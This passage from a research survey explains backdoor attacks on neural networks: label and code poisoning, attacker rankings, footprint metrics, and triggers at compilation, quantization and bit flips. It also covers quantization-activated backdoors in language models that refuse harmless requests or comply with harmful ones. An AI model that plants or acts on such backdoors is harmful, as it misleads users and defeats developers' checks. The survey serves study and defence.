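where w is a secret list of 16 weights and w · x is the weighted sum of the numbers. In the learnable rule, w picks out one position, so an input is a trigger if the number in that secret position is at least 512. In the hard rule, all 16 weights are random. The attacker trained the model to produce the payload on triggers, and the defender trained a copy of the same base model to answer whether an input was a trigger. Both had the same number of examples.

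The table gives the results with 10,000 triggers in training. Half of the test inputs were triggers, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Model | Learnable rule: attacker | Learnable rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

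With only ten triggers, both sides scored close to 0.50 on the learnable rule too, and they improved together as the number of triggers grew. Neither improved on the hard rule. The attackers' models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on their training examples, but they had memorized those examples without learning the rule.

The scores need to combine successes on triggers with false alarms on other inputs. With the hard rule, Llama-3-8B produced the payload on 30% of triggers and 30% of other inputs, so the trigger made no difference. The success rate alone would have suggested a weak backdoor.

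The hard rule belongs to a family that cryptographers use, but with only 16 numbers it is not cryptographically secure. It is still hard to learn with the kind of training that produces neural networks, which is enough to test whether an attacker's training can find structure that a defender's training misses. The experiment cannot rule out that a cleverer defender could find that structure.

Kaneko then tried more familiar triggers. In one experiment, the backdoor fired only when a text contained every string in a chosen set of up to ten. The attacker and the defender needed the same number of examples, or numbers one step apart on a scale that roughly tripled at each step. In another, three published attacks used sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers. The attacker scored 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender scored 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These attacks were designed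 to get past particular detectors, not to make the rule impossible to learn.

### What the theorem leaves out

The defender in the theorem has full access to the model and a representative set of labeled triggers. Full access does not provide the triggers, so a defender who has never seen the backdoor activate may have none, and an attacker can deliberately make triggers rare. Kaneko suggests that examples could come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an attack.

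In one experiment, the defender started with only the backdoored model, used an existing search tool called Piccolo to propose likely triggers, and labeled each input by whether the backdoor fired. For triggers made of one or two strings, this worked as well as having perfect labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about one step more data. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The training was the same in both cases, so the difficulty was in finding examples.

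The theorem covers only reconstructing the rule, which is a separate task from noticing that a model has a backdoor, finding one input that activates it, or removing it.

Finally, it covers only rules that enter through labels. Kaneko lists other routes: training inputs designed around the rule, random choices made during training, the weights, a secret supplied when the model is in use, and an outside service that the model consults. The paper sorts earlier work by route, by how much access the defender has, and by what the attack's inventors claim for it:

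| Earlier work | Route into the model | Defender's access | Claimed property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text triggers based on syntax, style or word statistics (2021, 2023) | Poisoned data | Black-box | Evades detectors |
| Backdoors that survive safety training (2024) | Poisoned data | White-box | Persists |
| Backdoors from poisoned human feedback (2024) | Poisoned preferences | White-box | Persists |
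| Digital-signature backdoor (2022) | Direct model modification | Black-box | Undetectable |
| Random-feature backdoor (2022) | Training randomness | White-box | Undetectable |
| Cryptographic circuits in a language model (2024) | Direct weights | White-box | Defender cannot find a working trigger |
| Functions chosen outright by the attacker (2025) | Direct choice of function | White-box | No efficient defense |
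| Kaneko's result | Labels of poisoned data | White-box | No barrier to reconstruction |

No known backdoor with cryptographic protection works by changing labels. Most such backdoors involve modifying the model directly, but the random-feature attack tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The mathematical boundary therefore separates label changes from all other attacks, which puts some training-time attacks in the same group as weight edits.

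### Attacks that resist the split

**Poisoned loss code.** Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, introduced the attack on loss-computing code. The malicious code makes triggered copies of each batch of examples and returns a blended loss:

loss = α₀ · (loss on the real task) + α₁ · (loss on the triggered copies).

A third term can help the backdoor evade defenses. Without seeing the data or the model, the attacker cannot choose the α values in advance, so the code calculates them during training to balance the two tasks. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network trained from scratch had 65.3% accuracy on clean images with or without the backdoor. The backdoored network gave the attacker's label on 99% of triggered images.

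Li and colleagues count this code attack as poisoning in their survey, while Gao and colleagues put code attacks in their own class. Both choices are reasonable, because the model learns from falsely labeled examples, as in any dirty-label attack, but those examples exist only in memory during training. Searching the stored dataset won't reveal them, so the defender has to read the code. In the three popular code collections that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined, the automated tests checked the shape of the loss but not its value.

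The case does not fit Kaneko's definition as written, because the training code itself depends on the trigger. The reasoning should still apply when the code only adds labeled examples, since a defender with enough similar examples could train on them too. A defender who finds the malicious code can read the trigger rule directly, without the theorem.

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) distinguish "model poisoning" from data poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker controls a federated learning participant's data, its training procedure and the weights it sends back, but not how the server averages the updates.

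Training a local copy on poisoned data is not enough, because averaging the participants' updates dilutes the malicious one. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the attacker therefore scales up the malicious update until it overpowers the others. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised participants to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor task, while an attacker who could only poison data needed 400.

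The distinction between data poisoning and direct changes to a model matters for estimating how many participants an attacker must compromise. It is less useful for explaining how the model learns the trigger. In the basic attack, the local model learns the trigger from labeled examples, and multiplying the update by a constant adds no information about it. Terms also vary. *FLAME* (2021) uses "model poisoning" for manipulating either the training process or the trained model, which are separate categories in the surveys.

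**Poisons designed around a secret key.** An attacker could keep the labels correct but compute training inputs that carry information about a secret rule. This is clearly data poisoning by the surveys' definitions, but Kaneko excludes it from the theorem because the poisoned inputs no longer come from the distribution on which the backdoor has to work. The same reasoning seems to exclude clean-label attacks that hide the trigger in altered pixels. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that gets cryptographic protection this way, so this gap in the theorem's coverage is theoretical for now.

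The theorem covers poisoned human feedback, in which an attacker corrupts people's comparisons between a model's answers and the developer then trains the model on them. As long as an efficient algorithm could compute the corrupted comparisons from labeled examples of the trigger rule, corrupting the comparisons and training on them count together as one training procedure.

Suppose a company poisons its own training data, trains a model on it and publishes only the weights. Kaneko's definition covers this case, because it lets the attacker run the training as long as the rule enters only through labels. The people who download the model have no dataset to inspect, so to them it looks the same as a model with edited weights.

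Researchers disagree about how to classify such cases. Gao and colleagues found the Trojan attack hard to place. Li, Hua and colleagues list it as requiring training but no poisoning, because the attacker retrains the network without the original training set. Li, Jiang and colleagues put it among the poisoning-based attacks in their survey. Tanveer's weight edits also resemble training, since the program that makes them reduces a loss on a trigger and a target output.

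The theorem gives limited reassurance to someone who downloads the model, because its guarantee that the trigger rule is learnable applies only if the company did no more than poison labels. A company that controls training can also tamper with the random numbers or edit the finished weights, and the user cannot tell from the download which it did.

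## Can attackers be ranked by what they know and control?

A company that trains a model can install a backdoor in more ways than someone who supplies a few of its training images. Extending that comparison to every kind of attacker gives a ladder with about seven rungs, from the least access to the most:

| Attacker | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can change | Possible victims |
|---|---|---|---|
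| Data contributor | Their own examples and anything public | Their own examples | Everyone who trains on the dataset |
| Labeler | The examples that need labels | The labels | Everyone who trains on those labels |
| Participant in joint training | Their own data and the shared model | Their data, local training and the update they return | Everyone who uses the shared model |
| Code supplier | The code and the kind of task it serves | Part of the training procedure | Everyone who trains with the code |
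| Supplier of a pretrained model | The model and the data behind it | Weights and structure, but not the customer's later training | Everyone who downloads the model |
| Hired trainer | The customer's data and chosen architecture | Data, training and weights | One customer and that customer's users |
| Insider with full control | Everything in the organization's pipeline | Everything in the pipeline | One organization and its users |

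Attackers with more access do not necessarily reach more victims. Gao and colleagues consider code poisoning the attack that requires the weakest assumptions about the attacker, yet they expect it to reach the most victims. A hired trainer has far more access but may reach only one customer.

In Li and colleagues' scheme, the suppliers of datasets, training platforms and finished models form a neat order. Defenses carry over in the opposite direction, so a method for repairing a downloaded model also works for someone who trained a model on an outside dataset. The order no longer holds once labelers and code suppliers are included.

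### Control without knowledge, and the reverse

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only labels, without putting a trigger on any of the victim's training images. Researchers had thought that models trained on clean images were safe from backdoors. The attacker first trains a private model on images that do contain the trigger, saving copies along the way. A program then searches for labels that would move a model trained on the clean images through nearly the same sequence of weights. Finally, the attacker changes the labels where the search points most strongly to a wrong class. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, changing 1,000 labels produced a 99.4% attack success rate and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8%.

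This labeler makes up for limited control with knowledge. In the basic version, the attacker knows all the training images and the victim's architecture, although Jha and colleagues also got the attack to work with incomplete knowledge of both. The attacker in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* can also only falsify labels, not add examples or change their order.

The labeler can also be a model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model, so whoever supplied the teacher also supplies the student's labels. An ordinary backdoor doesn't carry over to the student. One teacher had a 99.8% attack success rate, but its student had only 0.2%. Jha and colleagues then designed teacher outputs that did transfer the backdoor. The supplier of a pretrained model can therefore have full control over that model but control only the labels used to train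 its student.

The code supplier, by contrast, has a lot of control but little knowledge. In their attack on the code that computes the loss, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume that the attacker knows only the task, the possible architectures and the general type of data. The attacker never sees the data itself, but the malicious code has access to the examples, the labels and the model while it runs. It can also compute how the weights should change, though a separate part of the program makes the changes.

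Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the code supplier a "weaker" attacker than one who tampers with a model, because the code supplier sees so little. They also call the resulting backdoors "strictly more powerful" than earlier ones, because the payload can be a different task. Both can be true because "weaker" describes the attacker's position, while "more powerful" describes what the backdoor does.

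A data contributor may need to know a surprising amount. If someone else assigns the labels, the contributor has to use clean-label poisoning, and losing control of the labels weakens the attack. In *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested clean-label versions of two attacks that give each image its own faint trigger. Even with 80% of the target class poisoned, neither attack succeeded more than 2.2% of the time.

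Some clean-label attackers use a surrogate, a stand-in for the victim's model, to work out how to alter their examples. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024), which covers speech-interpreting software, assumes that the attacker has access to a surrogate. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, some attackers who contribute data must also know the architecture of the victim's model.

Earlier clean-label attacks relied heavily on knowledge of the entire training set, according to *Narcissus* (2022). Its attacker needs only representative examples of the target class and poisons as little as 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 images in the invented traffic-sign dataset. The attack is less reliable on some data. When *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* tested it with 0.3% of the training set poisoned, it succeeded on 98.9% of triggered CIFAR-10 images but only 13.6% of those from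 Imagenette, a set of larger photographs.

### Two attackers who cannot be ranked

Suppose the traffic-sign company faces three possible attackers. A photographer has read a description of the network's architecture and contributes 500 images, which the company's staff label. A programmer maintains the loss code the company uses. A hired trainer receives the company's data, code and chosen architecture, and returns a trained network.

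| Attacker | Knows | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Photographer | 500 training images; the architecture | The pixels of those 500 images |
| Programmer | The loss code | The loss code |
| Hired trainer | All 50,000 images and their labels; the architecture; the loss code; the finished weights | Images, labels, loss code and weights during training |

Let K(A) be the set of things attacker A knows and C(A) the set of things A controls. Attacker A ranks at or above attacker B if

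K(B) ⊆ K(A) and C(B) ⊆ C(A),

which means that A knows everything B knows and controls everything B controls. By this rule, the hired trainer ranks above the other two. The photographer and the programmer have no ranking in either column, because each knows something the other doesn't and each controls something the other cannot touch. Mathematicians call this a partial order: the rule ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

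The programmer's and the photographer's attacks depend on different decisions by the company. Replacing the loss code ends the programmer's attack but leaves the poisoned photographs in the dataset, while discarding the photographs leaves the malicious code running. This is true even though malicious loss code can paste stickers onto images in memory, which arguably lets the programmer do anything the photographer can. A points system could impose an order on the two attackers, but somebody would have to decide how much weight to give control of the photographs relative to control of the loss function.

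### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Researchers often describe access as white-box, grey-box or black-box, terms borrowed from software testing. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, defines these terms for attackers and defenders together. In a white-box setting, both have full access to the model, the training process and the training data, although the defender doesn't know whether the data is poisoned. In a black-box setting, the defender can only send inputs and observe outputs, and the attacker can influence the model only indirectly, for example by putting stickers on stop signs in the hope that someone photographs them for a training set. Any other setting is grey-box.

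These definitions combine knowledge with control, and they give one label to two parties whose access may differ. An attacker who trains a model and publishes its weights has full access, while a user who downloads the model has the weights but not the training data. Abad and colleagues give the user's position as an example of grey-box access.

The definitions also differ from those in other surveys. Gao and colleagues use the labels for access to the model, while Li and colleagues use them for knowledge of the training set. Applying all three definitions to the same four attackers gives different answers:

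| Attacker | Gao and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Abad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor who knows only their own poisoned files | Grey-box | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Contributor who knows the whole training set | Grey-box | White-box | Grey-box |
| Supplier of malicious loss code | Black-box | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Person who puts a sticker on a stop sign for others to photograph | Grey-box | Black-box | Black-box |

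Readers therefore can't tell exactly what the attacker knows and controls when a paper describes its attack only as "black-box". The paper could list both in one more sentence.

### Basic, advanced and adaptive attackers

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) tests a backdoor detector for trained image classifiers against three levels of attacker. For each class, the detector searches for the input that gives the widest margin between that class's score and the next highest score. A backdoor tends to make this margin abnormally wide for the attacker's target class.

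A basic attacker can add poisoned examples but cannot see the original training set or interfere with training. An advanced attacker also wants to evade human inspectors or automated defenses, and can train a surrogate model, control the whole training process, or both. An adaptive attacker controls training and knows exactly how the defense works.

The middle level is very broad, since it includes both a data contributor with a surrogate and a hired trainer with full control. It also combines goals with abilities. But the adaptive level adds knowledge of the victim's defense, which the seven-rung ladder leaves out.

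That knowledge made a large difference in the experiments. The detector caught 18 of 20 models backdoored by two attacks that control training but target other defenses. Wang and colleagues then created an adaptive attack by adding a training-loss term that narrows the suspicious margin. When this term had enough weight, the detector missed the backdoor, though clean accuracy and attack success both fell somewhat.

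A stronger version also widened the margins of the other classes. It escaped detection with a 96.0% attack success rate and 88.8% clean accuracy, but one pass through the training data took 642 minutes, while ordinary training took 35 minutes for 60 passes. Backdoors that escaped detection could still be removed. A repair method from the same paper, which caps the activity of each neuron, reduced the average success rate of the simpler adaptive attacks to 2.3%.

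The detector also missed backdoors planted by some attackers with much less access. It caught all ten models with a clean-label backdoor when the attack success rate was 94%, but only one in ten when the rate was 11%, because a backdoor that barely works leaves little to detect.

### Does more access make a backdoor harder to find?

The October 2026 study *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* ran a broader test, comparing ten attacks on four image datasets, mainly using a network called ResNet18. It measured differences between clean and backdoored behavior, called "footprints", in three places, called "spaces".

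In the input space, they compared each image with its triggered version, using ten metrics that range from pixel changes to estimates of how different the images look to a person. In the feature space, they examined the network's internal representation of an image just before its final decision. One metric there measures whether clean and poisoned images form separate clusters, and another measures the distance between the two distributions. A third, which the researchers introduced, compares the target class t with the poisoned images from each original class p:

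CDBI = average over p of (spread of t + spread of p) / (distance between their centers).

A high value means that the poisoned images blend in with the target class.

In the parameter space, the question is whether a few channels carry the backdoor. (A channel is a group of neurons that apply the same filter across an image.) UCLC is an upper bound on how strongly a channel can amplify changes in its input, and TAC measures how much the trigger changes a channel's activity. The researchers combined the two in a new metric:

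TUP = (TAC in the backdoored model / TAC in a clean model) × UCLC.

The table gives each attack's average position on a scale from 0, the smallest footprint, to 1, the largest.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Some training data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Some training data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Adap-Patch | Some training data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
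| Adap-Blend | Some training data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Some training data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| WaNet | Data and training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Data and training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Grond | Data and training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Data and training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | The finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

No attack has the smallest footprint in input, feature and parameter space at once. BppAttack changes images the least, by slightly reducing the number of colors, but it is conspicuous inside the network. Adap-Patch has the smallest feature footprint, although its attacker controls only some data. Grond has the smallest parameter footprint because its attacker, who controls training, suppresses overly sensitive channels.

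When the attacks are grouped by access, those with more control seem to leave a smaller footprint in the input and a larger one in the features and parameters. The average input footprint falls from 0.63 for the five data-only attacks to 0.44 for the four that control training and 0.27 for DFBA, the only attack in its group. The average feature footprint rises from 0.45 to 0.61 to 1.00, and the average parameter footprint rises from 0.49 to 0.53 to 0.91. However, the groups are small, the attacks have different design goals, and the researchers warn against treating the results as a ranking of attackers.

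The study's main finding is that an attack with a small footprint in one space (input, feature or parameter) usually has a larger one in another. This could happen even if shrinking one footprint did not enlarge another, because few attacks would be inconspicuous in all three spaces if the spaces were unrelated. Across 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, the correlation between input and parameter metrics averaged −0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.07. The correlation between input and feature metrics was −0.11, also with an interval that included zero. Feature and parameter footprints tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.35. There is stronger evidence that a measurement in one space cannot replace measurements in the others. Agreement between metrics was 0.50 higher on average within a space than across spaces, with an interval from 0.28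 to 0.62.

Failed attacks complicate the comparison, as they did for the margin detector. A version of Adap-Patch had the smallest feature footprint, but it worked on only 41.6% of triggered images. When the researchers excluded attacks with success rates below 80%, the same three attacks still had the smallest footprints, but Adap-Patch and Grond had only one configuration left each, so the researchers retrained both attacks 14 more times. Each kept its advantage over 28 comparison models on two metrics, but not on every metric.

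Even for DFBA, which puts its backdoor in one channel per layer, how large the footprint looks depends on the metric. That channel stands out under UCLC and TAC. But under TUP, which the researchers average over all the channels in one layer, several data-poisoning attacks have larger footprints than DFBA.

A footprint also helps a defender only if the defender can measure it. Most of these metrics require the trigger or the poisoned examples, and a hired trainer can withhold both. UCLC is the only one a user can compute from the downloaded weights alone. On CIFAR-10, it was 6.1 for a clean model and 17.8 for DFBA, whose attacker edits the finished model. For Grond, whose attacker controls training, it was between 3.2 and 3.6, below the clean model's value.

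## When does the backdoor enter the model, and when does it become active?

Papers on attack methods often divide backdoors into two stages. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) puts data poisoning and manipulated training in the training stage, and changes to a running model's weights in the inference stage. Other authors call the second stage deployment.

Researchers use the term "inference stage" differently. Li, Meng and colleagues use it for attacks that alter the model during inference, while Abbasi and colleagues also use it for attacks that only supply the trigger then.

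### Three moments

The confusion goes away if we separate when the attacker makes a change, when the backdoor becomes active, and when somebody gives the model the trigger. A backdoor is active once the model would produce the payload if it received the trigger, and dormant before then.

In the invented traffic-sign example, the attacker might hand over the stickered images in March. The company finishes training in May, and the backdoor is active from then on, although no stickered sign appears in front of a camera until August.

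The dates matter because defenders can check for a backdoor in two ways. They can run the model and look at its outputs, but this can reveal only an active backdoor. They can also inspect materials such as images, weights or code. This can work earlier, but only if they inspect what the attacker changed. In April the company could have found the stickers in its dataset, but it had no finished model to test.

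A backdoor planted through poisoned data becomes active during training, while most backdoors made by editing the weights are active immediately. Once active, a backdoor usually stays active. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) found that quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, either left such backdoors in place or ruined the model's ordinary answers. In other attacks, the backdoor becomes active months after the attacker's work, once the model has changed hands several times.

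### Malicious compilers

Before deployment, developers often run a model through a compiler, a program that translates it into fast code for a particular chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor to a clean model without changing its weights. They modified TVM, a widely used compiler, so that it inserts a trigger detector and a switch between the model's own output and the attacker's.

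The trigger is a pattern of repetition. The attacker picks a list s of M zeros and ones. An input x₁, x₂, … contains the trigger if there are a value A and a starting point Δ such that, for every i from 1 to M,

x(i+Δ) = A exactly when sᵢ = 1.

In a text, A could be the word "and", and the trigger a particular spacing between the "and"s. Seven "and"s with nine possible gaps each give 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, patterns. Clifford and colleagues searched Wikipedia for their pattern and found no match. In an image, they changed the colors in a 10-by-10-pixel patch by the smallest possible step. With three color channels, the patch has 300 color values, which gives 2³⁰⁰ patterns, far too many for a defender to try.

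The attack worked on every triggered input and did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Checks of the training data, the architecture and the trained weights cannot find the backdoor because it does not exist yet at those stages. Testing the compiled model could reveal it, but the tester would have to guess the trigger pattern.

That leaves the compiler and its output to inspect. Clifford and colleagues examined the machine code of an infected language model and found about 600 extra lines in a 12,000-line function. The purpose of the added functions could be guessed from their names, but an attacker who distributes the compiled model can remove the names. The researchers consider this kind of detection intractable in general, though possible for someone who knows the exact attack. A user who has the compiler's source code could also find the backdoor by reading that code line by line.

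### Honest compilers

In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the attacker publishes a model that does not respond to the trigger until the user compiles it with an official, unmodified compiler.

The attack exploits rounding. Computers store most numbers approximately, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and compilers rearrange arithmetic to save time. In tests with three compilers, the outputs changed by less than a millionth, and all 100 test images in each setting kept the same label.

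To turn this small difference into a different label, the attacker splits the network at its first activation layer, which passes on values above a threshold and blocks those below it. The attacker then computes a trigger that pushes the values entering this layer above those of any clean image. For a triggered image, the original and compiled models produce almost the same value, and the attacker looks for a threshold between the two. In an invented example, if the original model gives 0.5000001 and the compiled one gives 0.5000004, a threshold of 0.5000002 separates them. Finally, the attacker trains the rest of the network to give the target label when a value crosses the threshold and the correct label otherwise.

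Across six models, the trigger worked no better than chance before compilation and 100% of the time afterwards. Four backdoor detectors, including the margin detector MM-BD, found nothing in the uncompiled models. The compiled and uncompiled versions always gave the same labels on clean inputs, so comparing those labels would not have revealed the backdoor. The attack also worked when the attacker prepared it with a different compiler than the victim used.

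Chen and colleagues then looked for the same effect in 100 popular models with no known tampering. In 31 of them, they found "natural triggers", input features for which compilation changed the prediction. This result is much weaker than the deliberate attack because the search started from inputs on which the model's top two scores were almost tied.

Both attacks produce a backdoored program at compilation, but they require different precautions. Auditing the compiler could expose ImpNet but not the attack by Chen and colleagues, in which the compiler is not compromised and the attacker instead prepares the published weights. Behavioral tests of the uncompiled model would also miss that attack, because the backdoor is not active until the model is compiled.

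### Backdoors that wait for quantization

Quantization rounds a model's weights to a small set of values so that it needs less memory. A common method with N bits per weight uses steps of size

Δ = (largest weight) / (2^(N−1) − 1)

and rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of Δ. Suppose N is 4 and the largest weight is 0.7, so that Δ is 0.1. Every weight between 0.05 and 0.15 then becomes 0.1. An attacker can move a weight from 0.06 to 0.14 without affecting the quantized model at all. Moving another from 0.149 to 0.151 barely affects the original but shifts the quantized weight from 0.1 to 0.2. Over millions of weights, this gives the attacker room to make the two versions behave differently.

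*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) demonstrated this with image classifiers. During retraining, an extra term in the loss discouraged the backdoor in the full-precision model and encouraged it in the quantized one. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 9 to 29% of the time at full precision and 96 to 100% of the time after 4-bit quantization. Since CIFAR-10 has ten classes, a success rate near 10% can be chance, but 29% suggests that the backdoor was not completely dormant in some of the models.

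After a user quantizes such a model, the input must still contain the trigger, but much of the recent work on language models uses no input trigger. *ReQOR* (2026) considers three payloads: the quantized model inserts the attacker's content into its answers, refuses harmless requests, or complies with harmful requests that the original model refused. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) treats quantization itself as the trigger, so the same step activates the backdoor and triggers it.

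Ordinary test questions could reveal that a quantized language model refuses too much, but a quantized image classifier that misbehaves only when a sticker is present will still pass a test on clean images. Testing only the full-precision model would miss both problems because they appear only after quantization. The defender in *ReQOR* has both versions and can compare them, but does not know which misbehavior to look for.

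The attacker may also tamper with the quantization step. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes earlier attacks in which a compromised tool rounds weights in the direction the attacker wants. The backdoor enters the model at quantization, as it does at compilation in ImpNet, so even a thorough inspection of the original weights would miss it. In the paper's own attack, the attacker supplies only an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and doesn't know which quantization settings the victim will use.

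The same paper mentions a related attack in which the customer's fine-tuning activates the backdoor. The downloaded model looks harmless, so the customer has to test it again after fine-tuning. In the BadNets experiment with Swedish signs, by contrast, the backdoor was already active in the American network, and retraining weakened it.

### Bits flipped in memory

A running model's weights are in the computer's main memory, which stores each bit as a small electric charge and refreshes it about every 64 milliseconds. In a rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that cells in neighboring rows lose their charge before the next refresh, and their bits flip. The attacker needs an ordinary user account on the same machine and, in most versions, full knowledge of the model.

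The early estimate of 84 flips among 88 million weight bits comes from *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019). Gao and colleagues describe it as a calculation without physical flips. Rakin, He and Fan used ResNet-18, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. They found the neurons with the most influence on the target class, computed a trigger that strongly activates them, and worked out which bits of the last layer to change. The calculated backdoor made the model classify 92% of triggered test images as the target class.

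It turned out that the flips could not have been made as planned. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, measured real memory chips and found that only about 0.036% of the cells in a 128-megabyte block would flip. Memory is divided into pages of 32,768 bits, and the block has 32,768 pages. Assuming 34 flippable bits per page, they estimated the chance of finding a page in which k particular bits can all flip:

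p(k) ≈ 1 − (1 − q(k))^32,768,

where q(k) = (34/32,768) × (33/32,767) × …, with k factors.

The probability p is almost 1 for one bit, 0.03 for two and 0.00003 for three. The last layer of a small network fits on a single memory page, so an attack that needs dozens of flips there has almost no chance of succeeding. When Tol and colleagues applied the TBT method to another small network, ResNet-20, it required 44 flips. Only one of those flips was possible in their memory, and the attack success rate fell from 95.4% to 4.7%.

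They then designed an attack that needs at most one flip per page and carried it out on real hardware, which they describe as a first. Flipping 10 of ResNet-20's 2.2 million bits gave a 92.7% attack success rate and lowered clean accuracy from 91.8% to 89.0%. Larger models were harder to attack. For ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, the method needed 1,475 flips and lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to 68.9%.

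Later attacks flip fewer bits or require less knowledge of the model. In 2025, Li, Meng and colleagues introduced OneFlip, which changes a single bit of a full-precision model. On average, it succeeded on 99.6% of triggered inputs and lowered accuracy by 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* extended the idea to quantized models. *Tossing in the Dark*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, describes an attack that requires only partial knowledge of the model.

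Flipping one bit is enough to insert the backdoor, but hammering a real chip also flips bits the attacker did not choose. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OneFlip on three memory chips with a full-precision ResNet-20. It worked well on the chip with the fewest vulnerable pages, but on the worst chip its success rate was only 66.7% and the model's accuracy fell from about 90% to 64.2%. Their own method maps each chip's weak cells in advance and includes the unwanted flips in the attack plan. Its success rate was close to 90% on all three chips, and accuracy stayed above 83%.

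Much of that success comes from the specially computed trigger rather than the flips. When Roy and colleagues kept ResNet-20 away from the vulnerable pages of one chip, the trigger still worked 62% of the time on the 8-bit version and 49% on the full-precision one, the same as on an unaltered model. With the flips, it worked 95% and 90% of the time. A success rate reported without this comparison therefore exaggerates what the flips add. They tested only image classifiers and left language models to future work.

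Inspecting the model before deployment misses this attack because the bits have not yet been flipped. Inspecting the stored file later also misses it, because the flips exist only in memory and the copy on disk is clean. However, reopening the file may not remove the backdoor. In the attack by Tol and colleagues, the operating system keeps the altered copy in memory and supplies it again the next time a program opens the file.

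### One axis or several?

The table shows when the attacker acts and when the backdoor becomes active. The last column gives the latest check that could find the backdoor before the payload does harm. These checks can fail, especially if the defender doesn't know the trigger. The table leaves out monitoring of live inputs and outputs, which a defender could try in every case.

| Attack | Attacker acts | Backdoor becomes active | Last check that could catch it |
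|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Data collection | Training | Backdoor scan of the deployed model |
| Ordinary weight edit | After training | Immediately | Backdoor scan of the deployed model |
| Malicious compiler (ImpNet) | Compilation | Compilation | Inspection of the compiled program |
| Model prepared for an honest compiler | Before release | Compilation | Backdoor scan of the compiled program |
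| Image classifier prepared for quantization | Before release | Quantization | Backdoor scan of the quantized model |
| Language model prepared for quantization | Before release | Quantization | Ordinary testing of the quantized model |
| Compromised quantization tool | Quantization | Quantization | Testing of the quantized model |
| Model prepared for fine-tuning | Before release | The customer's fine-tuning | Testing of the fine-tuned model |
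| Bit flips | During use | During use | Comparison of the weights in memory with a trusted copy |

A classification by stage needs to record at least two times, when the attacker acts and when the backdoor becomes active. In four of the nine attacks, the attacker acts before the model is released, but the backdoor becomes active only when the user compiles, quantizes or fine-tunes the model. A taxonomy that records only the attacker's action would group these four with ordinary weight edits, and a user might conclude that testing the downloaded model is enough. Recording only when the backdoor becomes active would group ImpNet with the attack that uses an uncompromised compiler, and a user might audit a compiler that has nothing wrong with it. When the trigger appears is less useful for classification because triggers nearly always appear while the model is in use.

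Some attackers also act more than once. Abbasi and colleagues describe a 2023 attack in which the attacker trains a model that seems normal, then backdoors it after deployment by flipping a single bit. This attack needs two entries for insertion, one in training and one during use.

TrojanNet is also hard to assign to a single stage. The attacker trains one network to do a public task, such as recognizing traffic signs, and a secret one, such as recognizing faces. Malicious software later switches the network to the secret task by rearranging its weights in memory. Gao and colleagues list TrojanNet as a post-deployment attack, although most of the attacker's work takes place in training.

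When a backdoor becomes active determines when a user needs to test for it. According to *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, earlier research on hidden backdoors assumed that people evaluate a model in the form they deploy. That assumption fails when a user compiles or quantizes the model after testing it, so the tests need to cover the final version. Even testing the final version is too early to catch a backdoor that becomes active through later bit flips.

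## Which stages matter for language models and agents?

A language model often has more people working on it than an image classifier does. After the developer trains it, others may adapt it, quantize it, package it in a file and connect it to documents, memory and tools. An attacker can interfere at any of these steps, and some of the attacks don't change the weights, so anyone classifying them has to decide which count as backdoors.

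### Three phases or eight stages

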